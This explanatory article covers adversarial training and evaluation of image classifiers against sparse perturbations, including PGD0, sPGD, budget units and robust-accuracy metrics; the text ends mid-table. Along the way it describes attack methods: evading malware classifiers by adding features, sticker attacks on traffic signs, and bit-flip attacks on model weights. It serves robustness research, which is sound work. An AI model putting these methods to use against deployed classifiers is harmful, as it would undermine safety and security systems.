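# Adversarial training against sparse perturbations, and measuring its robustness by attack success at several budgets

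## Sparse attacks, dense attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, the developer alters each input so that the model does worse on it, then trains the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. How much this protects the model depends on the kind of alteration used. Most research has assumed a dense attack, which may change every part of an input by a small amount. A sparse attack may change only a few parts, but it may change each as much as the data format allows. Those parts could be pixels in a photograph, yes-or-no features in a description of a program, or bits in a stored file.

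### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in this way and that the model now gets wrong. Researchers had found such inputs for simple spam filters by 2004, according to a survey by NIST, the US standards institute (2025). For deep neural networks, the best-known early report is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They could not fully explain why a network that does well on new images would fail on images that look identical to them. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

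Finding an adversarial perturbation usually takes two quantities, the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The gradient has one entry for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly. A developer trains the model by using the gradient with respect to its weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

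*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, a one-line attack that moves every input value by the same small amount ε, up where the loss gradient is positive and down where it is negative. To see why this works, suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average size of m. If every input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by ε·m·n. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands of them. Sparse attacks don't benefit from this growth because they can change only a handful of terms in the sum.

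An attack that uses the model's gradients is a white-box attack, because it requires access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees only the output scores, or just the predicted label. Few real attackers have white-box access, but NIST's reason for testing with it is that a defence should be evaluated against the worst case.

### Hamming distance and L-infinity distance

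Limiting an attacker to small changes to an input requires a measure of how large a change is. For example, a nine-pixel greyscale image, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), might show a bright vertical bar.

| | Original | After a dense attack | After a sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 40, 200, 40 | 48, 192, 48 | 40, 200, 255 |
| Middle row | 40, 200, 40 | 32, 208, 48 | 40, 200, 40 |
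| Bottom row | 40, 200, 40 | 48, 192, 32 | 40, 0, 40 |
| Hamming distance from the original | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| L-infinity distance from the original | 0 | 8 | 215 |

The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two inputs differ, whatever the size of each difference. The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference, however many positions differ. A dense attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε = 8 could produce the second image but not the third, while a sparse attacker with a budget of k = 2 changed pixels could produce the third but not the second. Neither limit implies the other, which suggests why protection against dense attacks may fail against sparse ones.

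Papers often call the Hamming distance the "L0 norm" of the change. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) puts the word "norm" in quotation marks because a true norm must double when every entry of a vector doubles. Doubling a two-pixel change leaves the number of changed pixels at two. The other requirements hold, including the triangle inequality. For example, if A and B differ in two positions and B and C differ in three, then A and C differ in at most five.

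Shamir and colleagues also argued that adversarial examples at a small Hamming distance should be expected. They reasoned that for a network that distinguishes m classes, changing about m input values should be enough to move almost any input into any other class. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they found cases in which different changes to the same 11 pixels could make the network classify a digit as any other digit. Their analysis allows values outside the range of a real image, so it explains why such examples exist but doesn't give the number of pixels a real attacker would need.

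### Where an attacker can change only a few things

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, gave failed pixels, a sticker on an object and dirt on a windshield as real-world equivalents of a sparse attack. They considered dense attacks less realistic because the attacker has to adjust every pixel and colour channel of an image. They conceded that the main weakness of sparse attacks on images is that the altered pixels usually clash with their surroundings and are easy to see.

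Stickers on road signs are the most common example. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) showed that plain black or white stickers in one fixed position can work across different signs, so the attacker doesn't need to design a pattern for each one. Commercial systems are harder to fool than research models, though. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks from the academic literature on commercial systems. Some succeeded every time against certain functions, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. Stickers also fit the sparse attack model only loosely. A sparse attacker with budget k can imitate any sticker that covers k pixels or fewer. But a sticker over a twentieth of a 224 × 224 photograph covers about 2,500 pixels, and tests on images of that size usually stop at 100 or 150 changed pixels.

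Program files suit a sparse budget much better. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, described each Android app by a long list of zeros and ones, where a one means that the app has a certain feature, such as a particular system call or access to the internet. Every change therefore has size 1, which makes an L-infinity budget useless, because it forbids all changes if it is below 1 and allows any number of them otherwise. The limits on the attacker are the number of changes and the need to keep the malicious program working. Grosse and colleagues therefore only added features, all through one configuration file. Their attack computes the gradient, adds the absent feature that most raises the "harmless" score, and repeats this until the classifier labels the app harmless or the budget runs out. It got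 up to 85% of malicious apps past the classifier.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Write θ for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, S for the set of changes the attacker may make, and L for the loss. The developer then wants to solve

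min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change. The set S defines which changes are allowed. For a dense attacker, it contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. For a sparse attacker, it contains every δ that changes at most k positions and leaves a valid image.

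Training works through the data in batches of, say, 128 images, and each step goes in a fixed order:

1. With the weights frozen, attack every image in the batch, which gives 128 altered images.
2. Run the model on the altered images and compute the average loss against the original, correct labels.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it.

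Each batch needs a fresh attack, because the weights have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the model. The weights are then updated as if the attacked images were ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, under which gradient descent on the loss at the strongest perturbation also lowers the whole min-max objective. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact solution to the inner problem. Neural networks meet neither condition, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

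For step 1 they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. It then moves every value a short way in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and repeats. Each round replaces x′ with Π(x′ + α · sign of the gradient at x′), where α is the step size and Π is the clipping, or projection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. The seven steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network for every batch, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

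Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on a mix of clean and attacked digits, using the one-step attack, and cut its error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger values of ε, networks trained against the one-step attack adapted to its narrow range of examples and had no resistance to PGD. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained with PGD, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The protection a model gains therefore depends on how well the attack in step 1 solves the inner problem, which is much harder for sparse attackers.

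### Why the sparse problem is harder

Mądry and colleagues found evidence that the dense inner problem is manageable. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. An attack that reaches nearly the same loss from any starting point has probably not missed a much higher one. This reassurance does not extend to the sparse problem, because of three of its properties.

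One difference between dense and sparse attacks is the shape of the allowed set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The dense set is a box and therefore convex, since the average of two changes that both stay within ε also stays within ε. The sparse set is not convex. With k = 2, one allowed change might alter the top two corners of an image and another the bottom two, but their average alters all four. PGD works poorly on such a set. To get back inside a sparse budget, Croce and Hein's projection keeps the k pixels whose changes matter most and resets the others to their original values. A pixel that is slowly gaining importance is reset at every step, so the attack tends to stay with the pixels it chose early on. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 model trained adversarially against dense attacks. With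 20 pixels to change, this version of PGD left 25.2% of the test images correctly classified, while a combination of stronger attacks left 5.3%. The combination included their own sPGD, which adjusts a score for every pixel alongside the new pixel values.

Another difficulty is the size of each change. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and the possible error of its prediction grows with the squared length of the step. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a PGD step of 2/255 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of about 0.19, while turning a single pixel from black to white has a squared length of 3. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) stopped a trial attack just before the 100th and 1,000th steps and compared the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel on the margin between the correct class's score and the highest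 other score. At the later stop, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On five models for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually given to models at 224 × 224 pixels, it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which is no better than chance.

A sparse attacker must also choose which pixels to change, while a dense attacker decides only how to shift each value, and the sign of the gradient is a good guide to that. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 5 × 10^41 ways to pick 20 of them. Even allowing each chosen pixel only the eight extreme colours, with every channel fully on or fully off, multiplies the count by another 10^18. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, point out that finding the smallest successful set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

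The search is easier than these numbers suggest, because the attacker needs only one combination that works, and many may work. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified model in which 50 of the 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attack that changes 20 pixels succeeds if at least 10 of them are useful. Drawing sets of 20 pixels at random would take about 70 million tries. Swapping one pixel at a time at random, and keeping a swap only if it helps, takes about 300 tries. Real models can be just as easy to break. Zhong and Liu tested an undefended CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell from 93.9% to 0.0% when 20 pixels, about 2% of the image, were changed.

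### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Two figures summarise how a model fares under attack, and papers do not always use the same one. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the attack fails to break. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors within its budget. They differ in the denominator, and clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right, converts one into the other:

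attack success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy.

sTRADES, a model that Zhong and Liu trained against sparse attacks, has a clean accuracy of 89.8% and a robust accuracy of 61.7% at k = 20. Out of 1,000 test images, it classifies 898 correctly before the attack and 617 after it, so the attack succeeds on 281 of the 898, a success rate of 31.3%. The success rate against the undefended model is 100%.

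Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two models differently. Zhong and Liu also tested two models whose training had limited the sum of all changes to an image. One had a clean accuracy of 80.7% and a robust accuracy of 16.9%, the other 76.2% and 16.8%. The first has slightly higher robust accuracy, but the second has a lower attack success rate, 78.0% against 79.1%, because it classified fewer images correctly before the attack. Some papers also use "attack success rate" for a different quantity. Cinà and colleagues count an image that the model already gets wrong as a success with zero changes, so their attack success rate is 100% minus robust accuracy. For sTRADES that would give 38.3% instead of 31.3%.

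Both figures hold for one budget, so careful tests repeat the attack at several values of k and plot the success rate as a curve. They also hold for only one attack. An image that survives may be safe, or the attack may have missed a combination of changes that would alter the prediction. Only a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can alter the prediction, rules out the second possibility. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can lower it without any change to the model. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sTRADES had a robust accuracy of 61.3% under the standard combination of sparse attacks, and the new attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lowered it to 58.0%.

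## Deciding what counts as one change and which budgets to test

A sparse budget k limits the number of changes, so a tester has to define one change before choosing which budgets to test. In a colour photograph, one change could mean a whole pixel, one of the pixel's three colour values or a single stored bit. Papers differ on this, and many also write ε for the sparse budget, the same letter as for the dense one.

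### Pixels, colour values, features and bits

Zhong and Liu count pixels. A pixel counts as changed if any of its red, green and blue values differs from the original, so an attacker can change all three and still use only one change. Cinà and colleagues count each colour value separately, which triples the number of positions. Changes can also be counted in bits, a finer unit. An 8-bit colour value has eight binary digits, worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image hold 24,576 bits.

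| Unit | Positions in a CIFAR-10 image | Equivalent of 120 pixels | What one change can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 1,024 | 120 | Set three values anywhere from 0 to 255 |
| Colour value | 3,072 | Up to 360 | Set one value anywhere from 0 to 255 |
| Stored bit | 24,576 | Up to 2,880 | Move one value by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 |

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lists 120 pixels as the training budget of two sparse-trained models, sTRADES and its simpler relative sAT. A reader who took the figure to mean 120 colour values would underestimate the training attack's budget by a factor of three.

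The same number of bit flips can change a value by very different amounts. Flipping the top bit of the value 40 turns it into 168, a move of 128/255, while flipping the lowest bit turns it into 41, a move of 1/255. A smaller change can also take more flips. Going from 127 to 128 takes eight flips, because every bit changes, while going from 0 to 128 takes one. An attacker who flips the lowest three bits of every value in a CIFAR-10 image makes 9,216 flips but moves no value by more than 7/255, which a dense budget of ε = 8 allows. A bit budget for images therefore needs a rule about which bits the attacker can flip.

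Bits in a model's stored weights also differ in how much damage a flip does. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) attacked six image classifiers that store most of their weights as 8-bit integers and the rest at higher precision. After up to 64 flips at random positions, the median accuracy of five of the six had barely changed. When the flips were confined to the high-precision numbers, 32 or fewer reduced all six to random guessing in at least 89.8% of runs. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) targeted the bit that holds a weight's sign, and two flips removed 99.8% of the accuracy of VGG-11, an ImageNet classifier, compared with 17 flips for an older attack. Budgets for weight bits and pixels don't belong on the same axis, because a flipped weight bit affects every input, while a changed pixel affects only one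 image.

Binary features avoid the conversion problem because each feature is one bit, but they differ in whether the attacker can change them. An attacker who can only add features, as in the Android tests by Grosse and colleagues, can change only the features that the app lacks.

### How mixed units distort comparisons

Results in one unit do set limits on results in another. An attacker who changes k values touches at most k pixels, and one who changes k pixels touches at most 3k values. For an ideal attacker, then,

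success at k values ≤ success at k pixels ≤ success at 3k values.

By the same reasoning, attack success at k values lies between success at k bits and success at 8k bits. These limits can be far apart, so one result cannot be calculated from the other.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) call pixel budgets and colour-value budgets "not directly comparable" in *Sparse-RS*. Sparse-RS is a black-box attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it helps. They ran it with both kinds of budget on a CIFAR-10 model trained under a limit on the sum of all changes. The model got 81.0% of the test images wrong with a budget of 24 pixels, and 38.3% with a budget of 24 colour values. The gap is smaller when nearly every attack succeeds. On an undefended ImageNet model, the error was 95.8% with 50 pixels and 88.8% with 50 colour values.

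Readers can easily mistake a difference in units for a difference in attack strength when one paper counts pixels and another counts colour values. Cinà and colleagues found an error of 38.7% on a CIFAR-10 model at k = 24 colour values, while Zhong and Liu found 83.1% on what appears to be the same model at k = 20 pixels. Changing 20 pixels can change up to 60 colour values, so the second result is consistent with the errors Cinà and colleagues found at larger budgets, which were 73.0% at 50 values and 98.5% at 100.

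Mixed units can also put an attack at a disadvantage. σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, searches for the smallest number of changed colour values. In their tests, which counted values, it beat the rival attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons at fixed budgets. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested it with a budget counted in pixels. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with k = 20, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of the images correctly classified, while the standard combination of sparse attacks left 5% to 14%. An attack that minimises the number of changed values may change only one value in each of 20 pixels, although the pixel budget allows it to change all three. The two tests also used different models and numbers of steps, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to the unit.

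It can also be unclear whether the budget applies to each image or to the average across images. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that earlier generative attacks, in which a trained network produces the changes, kept only the average share of changed pixels within the budget, so they could change more pixels in difficult images and fewer in easy ones. Under a strict limit of 10% of the pixels in every image, more than 60% of the perturbed images from two such attacks exceeded the budget and counted as failures.

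### Choosing the range of budgets

In practice, researchers let a budget's share of the image fall as images grow, although keeping it constant would be the simplest way to carry a budget from one dataset to another. Zhong and Liu use 20 of 1,024 pixels (2.0%) on CIFAR-10, but 200 of 50,176 (0.4%) on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Keeping the CIFAR-10 share would have given a budget of 980 pixels on ImageNet-100.

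The number of changes an attacker needs does not seem to grow with the size of the image. The σ-zero attack had to change medians of 16 and 9 values on two MNIST models, where an image has 784 values. The median was 11 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with 3,072 values per image, and 5 on an undefended ImageNet model, with about 150,000. The models differ in more than image size, and images that a model already got wrong count as zero changes, which lowers the medians. Still, a budget set as a fixed share of an image's values would allow far more changes to a large image than an attacker needs.

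Shares also depend on the resolution at which the attacker works. Zhong and Liu tested traffic signs with a budget of 600 pixels after resizing every photograph, from originals between 15 × 15 and 250 × 250, to 224 × 224. One pixel of the smallest original becomes about 223 pixels after resizing, so the budget covers fewer than three of its pixels, compared with about 750 in the largest. If the attacker tampers with the camera's image before resizing, these are very different attacks, and the tester should count changes in the original.

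For a specific threat, the range of budgets should depend on what the attacker can do. A sticker, for example, covers a connected area, so the tester should count the pixels under the largest plausible sticker and also run attacks that keep all changes within one connected area. Croce and colleagues ran such attacks with 20 × 20 patches, which cover 400 pixels.

The range of budgets should stop before the changes alter the correct answer. A person may well read a handwritten 7 as a 1 once its top bar is gone, and a model that also labels it 1 has made no mistake. There is also a budget beyond which every model must fail on some images. Suppose two images with different correct labels differ in d positions. A third image that takes half of those positions from each is d/2 changes from both, and any label a model gives it will be wrong for at least one of the originals. Two photographs usually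 differ in nearly every pixel, so on CIFAR-10 this limit is close to 512 pixels, far above any budget in use. The limit can be much lower for digits on black backgrounds or short lists of program features, since two of these can differ in far fewer positions. For small budgets on photographs, Croce and colleagues assume that the changes are visible but leave the content intact. Showing people the attacked images at each value of k would test that assumption.

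Finally, the range has to include budgets at which the tested models differ. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, an undefended CIFAR-10 model still classified 20.6% of images correctly at k = 3 under the standard combination of attacks, but only 0.1% at k = 10. Testing it at larger budgets would add no information, so the main tests use budgets of 5 and 10 for that model and 20 for the adversarially trained ones.

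Recent papers test a wide range of budgets. *USAD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting attacked inputs, used 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. The other budgets are listed below, and the shares for ImageNet assume 224 × 224 images.

| Source | Unit | Budgets | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | Pixels | 3 to 30 on CIFAR-10; 20, 50 and 100 on ImageNet | 0.3–2.9%; 0.04–0.2% |
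| Zhong and Liu | Pixels | 10, 15 and 20 on CIFAR-10; 200 on ImageNet-100; 600 on traffic signs | 1.0–2.0%; 0.4%; 1.2% |
| Croce and colleagues | Pixels | 12 on MNIST; 24 on CIFAR-10; 50 and 150 on ImageNet | 1.5%; 2.3%; 0.1–0.3% |
| Cinà and colleagues | Colour values | 24, 50 and 100 on CIFAR-10; 100 and 150 on ImageNet | 0.8–3.3%; 0.07–0.1% |
| *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* | Pixels | 10% and 12% of each image | 10–12% |

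Ten percent of a 224 × 224 photograph is about 5,000 pixels, a hundred times the budget of 50 that other papers use at that size.

### The argument that about m changes should suffice

Shamir and colleagues estimate that changing about m input values is enough to fool a network with m classes. This would give testers a natural budget that doesn't depend on the size of the input. Their analysis covers networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions, and within each region the m output scores are a linear function of the inputs.

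1. Take an image x of one class and any image y of the target class. Move in a straight line from x to y and record the m scores along the way. They trace a path, made of straight segments, from the scores of x to the scores of y.
2. Go back to x, choose m input values and freeze all the others. Within the current region, an m × m matrix now describes how the scores respond to the m free values.
3. If that matrix is invertible, exactly one small adjustment of the free values produces any desired small change in the scores. Use it to move the scores along the recorded path.
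4. At the edge of a region, a ReLU switches on or off and the matrix changes. Compute the new one and continue.
5. At the end of the path, the scores equal those of y, so the network gives the altered image the label of y. Only the m free values have changed, so the Hamming distance from x is at most m, however often and however far each value moved.

Step 4 can fail if the new matrix sends the search back across the edge it has just crossed. Adding one more free value lets the search avoid this, and raises the estimate to m + 1. Shamir and colleagues could not rule out another failure, in which the steps keep getting shorter and the search never reaches its target.

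They tried the method on a small MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs and an accuracy of 95.72%. Their successful attacks used 11 pixels, which matches m + 1 for ten classes, and they found no adversarial examples with 10 free pixels. They chose the pixels that vary most across the training images. Many individual runs failed, so they launched 1,000 with random choices along the way and kept the best.

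Adversarial training does not change the number of classes or the network's piecewise linear form, so Shamir and colleagues concluded that it "should have no effect on the existence of adversarial examples". A model might learn to withstand the attack used in training, but other adversarial examples at a small Hamming distance should remain.

### Why sparse-trained models do better than the argument predicts

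CIFAR-10 models trained against sparse perturbations directly test the argument, because they have ten classes and are trained to resist this kind of change. Zhong and Liu found that at k = 10, models trained with sAT and sTRADES still classified 57.4% and 71.6% of all test images correctly. The attacker had more freedom than the argument requires, since it could change 10 pixels, which are 30 colour values, and any wrong label counted as a success.

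These figures are upper limits, however, and other results from Zhong and Liu suggest that the true values may be much lower. sTRADES classified 61.7% of images correctly at k = 20, but only 46.7% when Zhong and Liu confined the changes to two 3 × 3 patches. Two such patches cover at most 18 pixels, so an attack free to change any 20 pixels could have made the same changes but missed them. The gap is far larger on ImageNet-100, where sAT classified 61.2% of images correctly against changes to 200 scattered pixels but 10.0% against two 10 × 10 patches, which cover at most 200 pixels. The argument is about whether adversarial examples exist, so an attack that fails to find them at k = 10 cannot refute it.

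The assumption of unlimited values is a clearer weakness. Consider a classifier that calls a greyscale image of 1,024 pixels "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This classifier is linear, so it fully meets the argument's linearity assumption. Changing k pixels within the scale shifts the average by at most k/1,024, so an image with an average of 0.6 stays "bright" after any 102 changes. If values may leave the scale, setting one pixel to −103 flips the answer. Real images have bounded values, so a piecewise linear classifier with two classes can withstand far more than three changes to them.

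This also suggests how adversarial training could work despite the argument. In step 3, the required adjustment is the desired change in the scores multiplied by the inverse of the matrix. If training halves the response of every score to every pixel, each adjustment must be twice as large. The adversarial example still exists if pixel values are unlimited, but some of its pixels may now need to be darker than black or brighter than white.

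Zhong and Liu measured how much a tighter limit on the size of each change weakens an attack. They attacked an undefended ImageNet-100 model, which had a clean accuracy of 83.0%, by altering a circle of 208 pixels. The model classified 8.8% of images correctly when each value could move by up to 64/255, and 44.2% when the limit was 8/255. Altering a larger shape of 1,747 pixels made up for the tighter limit, leaving only 2.0% correct at 8/255. Shamir and colleagues had listed this trade-off between the number and size of changes as an open question.

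Theory for bounded values also gives a larger budget. Shamir and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Shafahi and colleagues, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, which shows that when every value must stay between 0 and 1, an adversarial example is guaranteed after a number of changes proportional to √n, where n is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55, but the constant factor could raise or lower the budget. Unlike m, √n grows with the size of the image.

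The other premises matter less or are harder to judge. Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 models are not piecewise linear because they use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. But softplus follows the ReLU closely, and the search could follow a smooth curve in small steps. The matrix in step 2 may also fail to be invertible, and it has no inverse in a region where too few ReLUs are active. Shamir and colleagues dismiss this problem because a random matrix is almost always invertible, but a trained network is not random. Running their search on sAT with no limit on pixel values would help separate these explanations. If it succeeded with 11 values, but only by going outside the range of a real image, the bound on pixel values would account for the model's resistance.

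## Training with a multi-step sparse attack

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples for every batch, so it needs an attack that finds damaging changes in a few dozen steps. PGD0, a sparse version of PGD introduced in 2019, is fast enough, but stronger attacks still fool models trained with it. sPGD, introduced in 2024, searches more effectively in a similar number of steps, and models trained with it are much more robust.

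### PGD0 and why it gets stuck

Croce and Hein kept PGD0 close to ordinary PGD. It repeats two operations:

1. Compute the loss gradient, scale it so that its absolute values add up to a fixed step size, and add it to the image. Every pixel moves, and those with larger gradients move further.
2. Clip all values to the valid range, keep the changes to k pixels, and reset the other pixels to their original values.

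The choice in step 2 depends on a gain for each pixel. If x is the original value, y the value after the gradient step and z the value after clipping, then

gain = (y − x)² − (y − z)²,

summed over the three colour values if the image has colour. Keeping the k largest gains gives the valid image closest to the one that step 1 produced.

This rule favours pixels that the attack has already changed. On MNIST, Croce and Hein trained with a step size of about 118, so the 784 pixels move by an average of 0.15 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. If earlier steps have turned a black pixel white, its gain stays at 1 even if its gradient drops to zero. A black pixel outside the chosen set can match that only by turning white in a single step, which takes a gradient nearly seven times the average. If it falls short, step 2 resets it to black, so it can't build up a change over several steps.

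Training with PGD0 at first appeared to improve robustness. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 model using 10 steps of PGD0 with k = 20, then attacked 500 test images at k = 10. Their strongest attack was CornerSearch, a black-box method that tests single-pixel changes and then combines the most effective ones. Under this attack, the model classified 46.0% of the images correctly, compared with 2.2% for an ordinarily trained model. Clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.3%.

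Zhong and Liu trained a different network the same way and tested it with newer attacks. With a budget of 20 pixels (k = 20), their PGD0-trained model classified 56.0% of the images correctly under PGD0, but only 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), the standard combination of sparse attacks. The model had learned to resist the changes that PGD0 tends to find, but other changes within that budget still fooled it.

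### How sPGD searches

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, introduced sPGD, which separates the choice of pixels from the choice of their new values. For every pixel, it stores a proposed change p and a score s. A mask m holds a 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and a 0 for all others. The attacked image is x + p·m, so a pixel outside the mask keeps its original value, but the attack still remembers its score and its proposed change. Starting from random values of p and s, each iteration works as follows:

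1. Run the model on x + p·m and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
2. Estimate how the loss would respond to each score, as g·p·σ′(s). Scale these estimates to a vector of length 1, multiply it by a step size β, and add the result to the scores.
3. Move the proposed changes by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them so that x + p stays within the valid range.
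4. Build a new mask from the k highest scores.
5. Stop if the model now misclassifies the image. If the mask has not changed for three iterations in a row, replace all scores with new random ones.

A small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere. sPGD therefore computes the gradient as if the mask were σ(s), which gives the factor σ′(s) in step 2. Here σ is the sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The attacked image still uses the mask of zeros and ones. Because scores carry over from one iteration to the next, a pixel's score can rise gradually until the pixel enters the mask, which PGD0 does not allow.

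Step 3 has two versions. With the projected gradient, the attack updates the proposed changes only for the k pixels in the mask. This matches the image the model received and refines the current choice of pixels. With the unprojected gradient, the attack updates the proposed change for every pixel, so pixels outside the mask already have useful values when they enter it. Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at exploiting a promising choice and the unprojected one as better at exploring alternatives.

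### One iteration on six pixels

This example uses a greyscale image of six pixels with values from 0 to 1, k = 2, and invented gradients. Zhong and Liu set α to 0.25 and β to 0.25 times the square root of the number of pixels, so β is 0.61 here and 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Pixel | Original value | Proposed change | Score | Gradient | New score | New change, projected | New change, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
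| 1 | 0.20 | +0.50 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.77 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.74 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −1.5 | −0.54 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.50 | 0.3 | −0.46 | +0.20 | +0.45 |

Pixels 1 and 2 have the highest scores at the start, so the model receives 0.70, 0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90, 0.40. The gradient at pixel 2 is positive, so brightening the pixel would raise the loss, but the proposed change darkens it. This makes g·p negative, and the score falls. At pixel 3, the gradient and the proposed change are both positive, and the gradient is large, so g·p·σ′(s) is 2.0 × 0.30 × 0.244 = 0.147. The estimates for all six pixels form a vector of length 0.202, so pixel 3's score rises by 0.61 × 0.147 / 0.202 = 0.44. Pixel 3 now scores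 higher than pixel 2, and the new mask contains pixels 1 and 3.

The next attacked image depends on which gradient step 3 uses. With the projected gradient, pixel 3 enters with its old proposed change, which gives it a value of 0.80. With the unprojected gradient, its proposed change first grows to +0.55 and is then clipped to +0.50, so the pixel enters fully white. For pixel 4, the gradient points toward darkening, but the proposed change brightens the pixel. The unprojected gradient shrinks that change to +0.05, and another step like it would make the change negative. The projected gradient leaves the change at +0.30, so the score of pixel 4 will keep falling although the pixel could be useful.

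Zhong and Liu measured how much each part of the search contributes by starting from PGD0 and adding the parts of the projected version one at a time. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained against perturbations with a limit on the sum of all changes. At k = 20, PGD0 with a single start left 49.4% of the images correctly classified. Splitting the perturbation into values and a mask of zeros and ones made the attack weaker, leaving 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores reduced this to 33.9%, and adding random restarts reduced it to 18.1%. So the split strengthens the attack only when the attack also has a good way to update the mask. The step sizes matter much less, as values of α from 1/16 to 1 left between 18.1% and 19.6% correctly classified.

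### Adapting sPGD to training

Zhong and Liu train with 20 steps of sPGD, because training can't run the 10,000 steps per image that an evaluation can. They also tried training with 20 steps of Sparse-RS, the black-box random search, but it gave hardly any robustness because random search needs far more attempts.

The settings that suit an evaluation don't work well with so few steps. The training command in the code for *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* sets a budget of 120 pixels, picks the projected or unprojected gradient at random, and restarts after 10 unchanged steps. Zhong and Liu varied these three settings for sTRADES, their stronger training method, and tested each resulting CIFAR-10 model with sAA at k = 20.

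| Setting | Choice | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Always projected | 41.5% |
| | Always unprojected | 39.4% |
| | Switch every five epochs | 51.5% |
| | **Random for each batch** | 61.7% |
| Training budget | 20 pixels | 34.0% |
| | 40 pixels | 39.7% |
| | 80 pixels | 54.5% |
| | **120 pixels** | 61.7% |
| | 160 pixels | 60.2% |
| | 200 pixels | 55.5% |
| Unchanged steps before a restart | 3 | 51.7% |
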